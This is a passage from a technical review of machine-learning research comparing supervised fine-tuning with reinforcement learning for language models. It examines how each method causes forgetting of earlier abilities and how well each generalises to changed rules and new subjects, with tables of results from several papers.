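| Outputs from another source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and runs SFT on the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct demonstration over an incorrect answer from another model. SimPO behaved like SFT despite using negative examples, so those examples do not seem to protect old abilities. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and both of these on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

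This is good evidence that on-policy sampling matters more than negative examples, although it comes from one task and one small model. The test also does not control for which questions each method learns from. SFT trains on every question, whereas a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers learns nothing from questions the model always gets wrong.

### The nearest correct policy

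Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma about rejection sampling explains part of this. If we sample answers from the model and keep only the correct ones, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model of any distribution that gives only correct answers.

To prove it, let p be the model's distribution and p(correct) the total probability it gives to correct answers. Let p′ be the distribution left after rejection sampling, which is p with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. For any distribution q over correct answers,

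KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p′) − log p(correct)

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q ‖ p′) is zero only when q equals p′.

Take a model that gives four answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and suppose that the second and fourth are correct:

| Answer | Starting model | Keeping its own correct answers | Demonstrator who always writes the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
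| Second (correct) | 0.3 | 0.857 | 0 |
| Third (wrong) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth (correct) | 0.05 | 0.143 | 1 |
| KL from starting model, in nats | 0 | 1.05 | 3.0 |

KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Both targets are perfectly accurate, but matching the demonstrator moves the model almost three times as far. Matching a demonstrator who always wrote the second answer would move it only 1.2 nats, so external demonstrations are not necessarily far from the model. Human demonstrations may often resemble the fourth answer, because people word things in ways the model rarely would.

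The minimum distance a model must move depends on how often it already succeeds. If it refuses one kind of harmful request only 1% of the time, any method that makes it always refuse must move it at least 4.6 nats. On-policy sampling avoids unnecessary movement from one good refusal to another, but it can't avoid the change from complying to refusing, because that is the purpose of the training.

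The lemma measures KL(new ‖ starting), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(starting ‖ new). Under the second measure, every perfectly accurate model is infinitely far from the starting model, because it gives zero probability to answers the starting model sometimes gave. Real models never quite reach zero. If each trained model in the example gives a total of 1% probability to the answers missing from its target, split in their original proportions, the distances become 2.35 and 4.18 nats. The order is the same as under the first measure, though this isn't guaranteed in general.

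### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward as repeating two steps, rather than jumping straight to the rejection-sampling distribution. The first step restricts the current policy to its correct answers. The second fits the model to that restricted distribution, which amounts to supervised learning on the model's own successes. Under their theorem, if the policies the model can represent form a convex set, this process ends at the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL from the starting model.

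The proof applies only to policies that form an exponential family, a class in which log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this condition. The proof also assumes that every policy gives every answer a nonzero probability and that one policy is perfectly accurate. These assumptions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit.

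Actual updates also differ from the idealised steps. If each answer in the example had its own logit, a policy-gradient update would raise the second answer's logit six times as much as the fourth's, because the second answer is six times as likely. Training would gradually concentrate probability on the second answer, and the distance would rise past the minimum of 1.05 nats towards 1.2. This is still far below the 3.0 nats of the unlucky demonstrator.

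### Oracle demonstrations

If forgetting depends on how far the model moves, SFT should forget little when its demonstrations come from the nearest correct policy. Shenfeld and colleagues could compute that policy exactly in their toy task, so they used it to generate "oracle" labels and trained the network on them with ordinary SFT. The network forgot less than it did with RL and achieved the experiment's best trade-off between learning and forgetting. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL.

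The published formula for the oracle minimises the second direction of KL, which is infinite if a wrong label has any probability under the starting model. Counting only the correct labels gives a sensible solution, which is the rejection-sampling distribution from the lemma. The equivalent for a language model is therefore easy to produce by sampling from the starting model, keeping the correct answers and running SFT on them.

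Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tried this under the name Self-SFT, and it forgot heavily. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, and measured the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. These are the results for the one-billion-parameter Llama after training on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

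| Method | Source of the answers | Drop on other tasks, in points | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A 70-billion-parameter Llama | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| Self-SFT | The starting model | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| GRPO | The current model | 0.3 | 4.1 |

Self-SFT moved the model far from where it started, even though the target distribution was nearby. The model may have fitted the particular texts it was trained on, because Chen and colleagues drew just five answers per question from an enormous range of possible texts, then trained on the correct ones for two epochs. In the toy task, samples represent the target well because there are only ten possible labels.

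When Chen and colleagues had the model write a new set of answers at the start of each epoch, SFT on those answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. So the samples do not have to come from the current model at every update, and getting the benefit takes much less compute.

### Mode-seeking and old behaviour in the target

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why RL preserves old behaviour better than SFT, even though SFT minimises forward KL, which is mass-covering and might be expected to preserve more. One bell curve stands for old behaviour and another for the new task. If the model is a single bell curve, SFT does preserve slightly more, losing 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve while RL loses 0.70, where 1 is complete overlap. If the model already has a separate component for each, RL moves the new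 component to its target and leaves the old one nearly unchanged. SFT stretches the new component and takes probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the overlap. RL also began to forget when they moved the target further away.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved results for the two-component picture. Let b be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If the two kinds of behaviour do not overlap, SFT on new data alone adds this to the loss:

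log(1 / (1 − b))

The term is 0.69 when b is 0.5 and zero when b is zero, so the loss is lowest when the old behaviour is gone. RL keeps a share of the old behaviour, but in the proof's set-up the RL target explicitly contains that behaviour and the SFT data do not. If a tenth of the SFT examples showed the old behaviour, the best SFT model would keep a tenth of its probability on that behaviour. The result therefore depends as much on what each method's target contains as on the direction of KL.

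The picture of two bell curves also leaves out prompts and the weights that answers to different prompts share. Training on a demonstration of a chemistry answer does not directly target the model's answers to history questions, but it can damage them because the same weights produce both.

Chen and colleagues' language-model experiments are more informative about practical RL. Removing GRPO's KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its starting point, made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty is therefore not usually what prevents forgetting. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm that does not compare responses with each other, also caused little forgetting in five of six experiments with the larger models. In the sixth, Llama lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 27.8 with SFT.

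Replay is another way to keep old behaviour in the training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method where the latest checkpoint answers a small set of old prompts, and its good answers are added to the data for the next round of SFT. The authors attribute the reduced forgetting to the answers being on-policy. The quality of the answers also matters, because replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original examples.

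### Selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, gave a different explanation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best score by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, the model's score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT and rose to 48.3% after GRPO.

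Part of this difference may come from how much each method learned. SFT reached 62.2% on questions about pathology images, while GRPO reached only 41.3%. The SFT runs also used ten times the learning rate. On-policy training alone was not enough to prevent forgetting, since the MMLU-Pro score fell to 35.4% with ReMax, another RL algorithm.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, Lai and colleagues attribute RL's stability to selective updates. RL in effect skips any question whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the demonstration even when the question is far beyond the model's ability. They offer this as an explanation suggested by their data, not a proven one.

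Other results fit it poorly. REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce forget little, even though they keep updating on questions the model always gets right. Self-SFT skips questions the model cannot answer but still forgets a lot. When Lai and colleagues removed every question that the model failed in all its initial attempts, forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5, although this also removed about half the data.

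### Forgetting caused by style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple classifier that a demonstrator's style can cause forgetting even when every demonstrated answer is correct. The classifier scores several wordings of each of two meanings and outputs the wording with the highest score. Suppose the demonstrator always expresses "yes" in the same words but varies the wording of "no". SFT raises the score of that one "yes" wording on prompts typical of the new task. Because the classifier is linear, the score also rises on old prompts that resemble them, so the classifier can output "yes" where "no" is correct.

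RL rewards every correct wording equally. If the classifier starts with no preference among wordings, exact RL updates never create one, and the classifier makes no errors on the old task. Real language models start with strong preferences, so this perfect retention is an idealisation. The SFT result seems more relevant to human demonstrations, because a small group of writers will have habits that correctness checks do not remove.

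The fit between demonstrator and model also seems to matter at larger scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 32B wrote the demonstrations used to train Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. SFT caused much broader forgetting in Gemma than in Qwen3 14B, which even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond. The paper attributes this to compatibility between teacher and student. But the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model had not, so Gemma also had more to forget.

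### Where the KL relation weakens

Later measurements support a link between KL and forgetting, but a looser one than the toy task suggested. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their one-billion-parameter Llama and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. One Self-SFT run with a KL of 3.0 lost 14.0 points, while a GRPO run with a KL of 70.6 lost nothing. The first model was trained on MMLU and the second on Countdown, so their KL values may not be comparable.

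*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) directly tests whether KL predicts forgetting in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. On one dataset, larger KL was moderately correlated with more forgetting. On a biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six models, so neither result is strong. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which covers the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shenfeld and colleagues used, also reports that KL does not fully predict forgetting. RL preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities but learned the new task more slowly.

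Two papers that appear to support the link between KL and forgetting are not independent evidence for it. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues, but it also uses KL as a proxy for forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link and derives from it that a mismatched teacher causes extra forgetting, even in on-policy training.

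### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

The most serious challenge to the on-policy explanation came in November 2026. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and reproduced the heavy forgetting. They then cut the SFT learning rate to between a fifth and a tenth of its value, and the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32. Smaller batches give the model more updates in the same two epochs, so it can still learn the task in small steps. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points:

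| Llama model and new task | Original SFT | Gentler SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8 billion, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| 1 billion, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1 billion, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, a 33-point loss became a gain of about half a point with the same off-policy demonstrations. GRPO still had a clear advantage with the smaller model on MMLU, and it retained more in both one-billion-parameter comparisons. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate, using Self-SFT, and found that the model forgot less but could not reach the same accuracy. Joshi and colleagues' runs used more updates, which may explain the different outcome.

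These results contradict the idea that off-policy data must cause severe forgetting, but they do not refute the KL relation. Joshi and colleagues tracked changes in the weights and the training loss, neither of which predicted severe forgetting, but they did not report KL. Gentler SFT may work by keeping KL small.

The disagreement with Shenfeld and colleagues is harder to resolve, because their search already included low learning rates and small batches. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the same kind of chemistry questions from 33.9% to 68.6%, while its scores in nine other categories fell by an average of 1.4 points. They had difficulty reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in a later paper from Shenfeld's group and do not know why. A lower learning rate is not always safer, since it left instruction following worse in Ren and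 colleagues' one-epoch run on long reasoning.

An average can also hide a large loss. In the chemistry run, instruction following fell by nine points while programming improved by almost six. At the highest learning rate, scores fell on average by 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write an answer, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Some of the forgetting may therefore be a failure to express knowledge the model still has.

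Tuning did not bring SFT level with on-policy training on every task. After training on bar-exam questions, the best SFT model had gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks. An on-policy method that learns from the same demonstrations gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, the score fell from 77.2% to 65.2% with SFT and to 70.9% with the on-policy method.

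Joshi and colleagues found that testing three of the model's earlier abilities, general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of training settings as testing all nine categories. Developers can use this approach only for abilities they have a test for. On-policy training was less sensitive to the learning rate in these experiments, which makes it more attractive when developers want to preserve something they cannot easily measure, such as honesty in unusual situations.

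## Direct comparisons on tasks unlike the training tasks

Researchers compare how well SFT and RL generalise out of domain by training copies of one model on the same task with each method, then testing them with different rules, pictures or subjects. RL did much better in the best-known experiments. Later experiments reproduced the gap and then closed most or all of it by changing the SFT data, so the outcome depends heavily on which factors a comparison holds equal.

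### From Reddit posts to news articles

Such comparisons predate reasoning models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The supervised models learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The feedback models were also trained with RL against a reward model that had learned from people's choices between summaries. Both kinds of model then summarised CNN and Daily Mail news articles with no further training, and people rated the summaries on a seven-point scale for four aspects of quality. The feedback models did significantly better. The one with 6.7 billion parameters did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long.

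People wrote the demonstrations, so the result is unusually relevant to training on human data. But the RL models also learned from human judgements, which the supervised models did not. Reddit summaries vary in quality, and a model that has learned which ones people prefer may write better summaries than the demonstrators did, even of other kinds of text. The experiment shows that preferences learned on one kind of text can carry over to another, but not how much on-policy sampling contributed to the result.

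Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RL from human feedback generalised better than SFT but made the model's outputs less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, also describes RLHF models as doing well on new prompts while concentrating probability on a few likely answers. The lost variety hardly matters to someone who wants one good summary, but it does matter if developers later use the model to write training data.

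### Changed rules for cards and navigation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the card-game experiment that Lambert describes. The title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, has become shorthand for the debate. The player gets four cards and must combine their values, using each once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand contained at least one of these cards, so the model always had to use a card value it had never seen in training.

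In the second task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It turned by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast", during training, but had to say "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule in both tasks, and each task had one version with text only and one with images.

All runs used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that reads text and images. Chu and colleagues gave it some SFT, then split the training. One branch continued with SFT on expert answers, and the other switched to PPO with a verifier. If an answer was wrong, the verifier told the model so and let it try again, up to a limit of five steps for a hand of cards and two for a navigation move. The two branches used equal amounts of computation. Scores are in per cent:

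| Test | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new action names | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new action names | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits after training on black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, other cities after training in New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

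RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the sizes of the changes need careful interpretation. The scores for new action names measure accuracy on single steps. If mistakes were independent, a model that gets 80.8% of steps right would complete 12% of ten-step routes, and one that gets 91.8% right would complete 43%. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new names. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, and its scores correspond to 3 completed routes before either method was applied, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL.

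The model may also have kept its ability to navigate despite the fall to 1.3%. The published example routes begin with a turn, and two failed attempts end an episode. A model that works out the right direction but still answers "north" instead of "left" could therefore score close to zero.

RL has to generate its attempts as well as learn from them, so by Chu and colleagues' formula it uses three times as much computation per training token as SFT on the card task and 2.7 times as much on navigation. With the same total computation, the SFT branch therefore trained on nearly three times as many tokens, all under one rule. Both branches started from a model that had already been through some SFT, and that model got 80.8% of the steps right under the new action names. The model could evidently still follow a new rule after a little SFT, but not after much more of it.

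On the text card game, RL improved more under the new rule when the model had more verification steps. The score rose by 6.0 points with up to ten steps, 3.0 with five, 2.2 with three and 0.5 with one. Most of the improvement therefore depended on practice at correcting rejected answers, which the expert demonstrations did not provide. Chu and colleagues tried to rule out this difference as the cause of SFT's poor generalisation by running SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and verifier messages. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself, not its data, causes memorisation. But the transcripts all used the same rule, so this experiment did not test SFT on data with varied rules.

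The published example prompt with the new values says the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, but a later line about the output format still says they count as 10. If the real tests used this wording, they partly measured which of two contradictory instructions a model followed.

When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the base model without any SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer. RL also failed when it started from a heavily overtrained SFT checkpoint that got under 1% of navigation steps right with the new action names. RL could not stop the model from falling back on the training rule. So RL needed a starting model that could already produce usable answers and still respond to changes in the prompt.

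### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a larger shift than a changed card value. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they asked whether training on mathematics helps or harms a model in other subjects. They compared more than 20 published reasoning models with their base models. The RL-trained models' gains generally transferred better to other subjects, while the SFT models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The models also differed in data and design, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment.

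They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. Two SFT runs copied correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, written either with or without its long "thinking" mode. The RL run used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. The table gives average scores in per cent, with four tests in each group:

| Tests | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
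|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports averages of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning and 45.2 for SFT on short solutions, but the individual scores it lists average 51.0 and 44.1.

SFT transferred unevenly to other kinds of reasoning. With long reasoning, the model's score on science questions rose from 42.6% to 55.9%, while its programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. The clearest difference is on IFEval, in the last row, where the two SFT models scored about 42%, down from 69.2%, while the RL model scored 70.0%.

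The SFT model, which was trained on long reasoning, may have generalised poorly because it learned to apply the long deliberation that suits competition problems to every task. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. At 158 places, the SFT model chose a token that the base model would have ranked lower, and many of these tokens were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The RL model did so at 14 places.

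Some of the loss may come from models not answering in the expected form. One of the four tests in the last row, HaluEval, asks for a yes-or-no judgement on whether a text contains invented information, so guessing should give about 50%. The SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. The base model and the RL model were also below 50%, at 35.7% and 40.7%. Scores near zero suggest that the scoring program found no usable answer. Failing to give a usable answer is a real defect, but it differs from being unable to judge the text.

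The "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues use to rank models is also unreliable, and the plain scores are a better guide. The index divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics, so it becomes extreme for a model that learned little mathematics. The SFT model trained on short solutions gets +742 for other reasoning and the RL model gets +80, although the RL model scored higher. Nearly all of both models' relative gains on other reasoning come from one planning test, on which the base model scored only 10.7%.

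The comparison also depends on how well each method was set up, including how long SFT ran. On the 2024 AIME problems, Huan and colleagues' RL model scored slightly higher than their best SFT model (55.7% against 52.0%), whereas Ren and colleagues' RL run scored far lower than SFT. Both teams used the same base model, so a single pair of runs cannot settle which method is better in general.

### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

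The sentence stating the rule was the same throughout Chu and colleagues' SFT data. A model that reads "jack counts as 10" and applies it therefore has the same training loss as one that ignores the sentence and always uses 10.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, directly tested whether models learn to ignore the rule. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The model learned Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. In a "fake" version of the test, the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones, so a model could succeed only by disregarding the prompt.

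After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles, none of those with new names and 93% of the fake ones. It could still solve the puzzle but no longer followed the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way on both tasks. Qwen was an exception on the card game, where it kept some ability to follow new rules and solved only 1% of the fake hands.

The remedy was to vary the rule during training. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues replaced the four moves in each example with random words and explained them in the prompt. For the cards, they used several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for jack, queen and king. They also tried demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of card hands solved, with Qwen before the slash and Llama after it:

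| Training | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| RL after brief SFT | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

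Training on varied rules was enough when the face cards were worth 5, because the model already knew how to calculate with small numbers. It hardly helped when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test. That test requires a model to read a new rule and calculate with unfamiliar numbers, and varied rules taught it only to read the rule. Reasoning demonstrations taught both skills, even with a fixed rule, presumably because working through a hand includes stating what each card is worth.

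In Sokoban, training with varied move names raised success on renamed moves from zero to between 84% and 92%, even without reasoning. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes, combining varied rules with reasoning gave success rates of 40% for Qwen and 30% for Llama, compared with 10% and 2% for RL. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of its training puzzles, though, so it was a weak baseline.

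Fixed prompts explain why SFT could fail, but not why RL failed less, because the prompts in Chu and colleagues' RL runs also stated just one rule. A model that ignored the rule could therefore earn the same reward as one that read it. RL probably failed less because it did less damage to the starting model's ability to follow instructions, which fits the forgetting experiments, where RL moved the model less. Lin and colleagues tested a related idea by penalising changes to the weights during SFT. With a strong penalty, Llama's success on renamed Sokoban moves rose from zero to between 48% and 67%, but its success on ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. Varied prompts worked better and barely reduced ordinary performance.

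To produce the reasoning demonstrations, Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters using RL on each task, sampled 16 answers to every prompt and kept the correct ones. The SFT models that beat RL were therefore trained on answers from a model that RL had already trained on the same task. The RL models in the comparison were trained on the same kind of demonstration for only ten updates before RL began. Lin and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint of every run by its average score on the tests, including those with changed rules. In their runs, the score of answer-only SFT under changed rules typically rose briefly and then collapsed, so this choice can hide a decline that a developer without those tests would not notice.

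Varying the prompt remains just as useful for human demonstrations, because a model may learn to ignore what the system prompt says if it is the same in every demonstration. This is easy for Sokoban, where a program can rename the moves and update the answers to match. It takes more work when a new instruction changes what a good answer would be, because somebody then has to write that answer. Developers also have to guess which parts of the prompt will change later.

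### One answer per question or eight

In most comparisons, SFT uses one answer per question while RL generates many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, measured the effect of this difference. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of questions outside mathematics, including science, medicine, planning, common sense and exams in Chinese. Their RL run used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

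For SFT, they collected answers from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The other was the RL-trained model itself, which had started as a copy of the model they were about to fine-tune. With one correct answer per problem, this gave about 15,600 and 14,500 examples. They then enlarged the datasets in steps to match what the RL run had used:

- One correct answer for each problem that RL had solved at least once came to about 10,000 examples.
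- As many correct answers per problem as RL had found came to about 39,600.
- As many answers per problem as RL had generated, right or wrong, came to about 138,000. About 98,600 of these had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to copy them in full.

These are the average scores on the twelve tests, in per cent. The untrained model scored 33.8 and the RL model 43.8:

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | All rollouts matched |
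|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

In mathematics, SFT performed about as well as RL with one answer per problem. On other tasks, SFT matched RL only when it trained on as many answers as RL had rollouts and most of those answers came from the RL-trained model. Training on the 39,600 correct answers closed most of the gap. The best mixture took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model in the smaller dataset and 90% in the larger one.

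Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise even better than RL. Their results are good evidence that it can match RL, but weak evidence that it can do better. SFT averaged 44.4 and RL 43.8, each with a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, so the difference of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the team chose the best mixture by comparing scores on these same tests. When they repeated the experiment with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

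Fine-tuning on the RL-trained model's answers still requires an RL run to produce them. Matching the rollouts equalises the computation spent on learning from answers, but leaves out the computation used to train the model that wrote them. The experiment does show that a model can learn most of what RL teaches from a fixed set of answers. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, where SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL.

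The Qwen3-14B row is closer to the situation of a developer with human demonstrations, because the answers come from a capable source other than the model being trained. Training on nearly nine times as many of these answers raised the score by less than two points and left it seven points below RL, so quantity alone did not make up for answers that were unlike the model's own. The gap was smaller with the Qwen3 base model, at 39.7 against 42.5 for RL.

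### Where the extra answers helped

Training longer on the same answers did not have the same effect. When Hou and colleagues trained on the 39,600 correct answers three times, scores outside mathematics were lower than after one pass through 138,000 examples, which takes about as much computation. Scores were also lower when the team kept only one, two or four of the eight answers to each problem and repeated them to use the same amount of computation. With long chains of thought, however, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition worked better than new examples. Perhaps Qwen2.5 could fit answers close to its own style in a single pass and gained little from seeing them again.

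Copying wrong answers may have helped because, in these data, they were usually sound attempts with a mistake somewhere, which would not be true of harmful answers or lies. Two language models rated a sample of the wrong answers, and found the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with additional correct ones changed the average only from 43.7 to 43.4.

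Hou and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that more answers cover more ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, such as factoring or arguing from symmetry, which gave 138 methods in total. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these, and eight covered 132. To test whether rare methods matter, they removed them from the training data. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times instead of 550, and 40 of the answers that used them were correct instead of 108. These counts show that the demonstrations influence which methods a model tries later, but not how much of the overall gain comes from those methods.

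They also prove a version of this claim for a very small transformer. In their setup, each kind of question has several valid methods, and the demonstrations mostly use one. In SFT, each method's learning signal grows with its frequency in the demonstrations, so rare methods stay weak. In RL, every correct method earns the same reward, and the model learns them all equally. If a test question requires a specific method, the RL model succeeds, while the SFT model succeeds only if the demonstrations used that method often enough. But like Liang and colleagues' proof about style, this one assumes exact RL updates and no initial preference among methods. A real model cannot earn a reward for a method it never tries, so RL may narrow its range of methods, as the loss of variety after RL from human feedback suggests.

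Much of the gap at one answer per problem may have a simpler cause: the scoring program could not find an answer in some responses. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, the SFT model trained on the RL-trained model's answers 19.4%, and the one trained on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. The last score is far below guessing, which suggests this problem, as with HaluEval.

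Without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, the averages over the other ten tests are 37.5 for the untrained model, 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, 43.2 for SFT on the RL-trained model's answers, 44.5 for the 70% mixture and 44.7 for RL. The mixture then nearly matches RL at one answer per problem. The larger datasets may therefore have helped partly by teaching the model to end its answers in a form that a program can read.

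### What a fair comparison would match

Training on only the 10,000 examples whose problems RL had solved gave better results outside mathematics than training on the larger set of about 15,000. Hou and colleagues suggest that training on problems that are too hard for the model can harm it. RL avoids this automatically because it in effect skips problems that the model always fails or always solves.

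*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies this effect in models that read images. According to Hou and colleagues, it attributes part of RL's advantage to this implicit selection of medium-difficulty problems. It proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. The explanation is a criticism of comparisons that give both methods the same questions, since RL in effect learns from a selected subset of them.

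A single experiment cannot equalise everything between SFT and RL. If both methods get the same questions, RL sees more answers, and matching the number of answers requires somebody to produce the extra ones for SFT. If both get the same computation, SFT can train for longer on narrow data. What to match depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out why RL generalises, researchers should match the data as closely as they can, as Hou and colleagues did. For a developer who has 1,000 human demonstrations, a large supply of prompts and some way of scoring answers, a comparison in which both methods use the same amount of human time would be more informative, even though RL would then see far more answers.

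| Comparison | Held equal | Left unequal | Who wrote the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Training task and news test | RL also learned from human preferences | Reddit users |
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, estimated computation | SFT had more training tokens; RL practised with a verifier's feedback | A solver for the cards, stored expert routes for navigation |
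| Huan and colleagues | Base model, mathematics problems | RL had many attempts per problem; SFT had a larger model's solutions | Qwen3-32B |
| Lin and colleagues | Base models, tasks, way of choosing checkpoints | SFT had far more training on reasoning from an RL-trained model | Search programs for the answers, an RL-trained Qwen3-8B for the reasoning |
| Hou and colleagues, one answer per problem | Base model, mathematics problems | RL had eight rollouts per problem | Qwen3-14B, the RL-trained model, or both |
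| Hou and colleagues, all rollouts | Base model, problems, number of rollouts | The best SFT data required an earlier RL run | Mostly the RL-trained model |

Only the oldest comparison in the table used demonstrations written by people, and it gave RL extra human judgements. The others used answers from programs or models, on tasks where a program can check the result. They therefore don't show how SFT on human demonstrations of honest or harmless behaviour would compare with RL in unfamiliar situations.

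## What a reward adds to a fixed set of data

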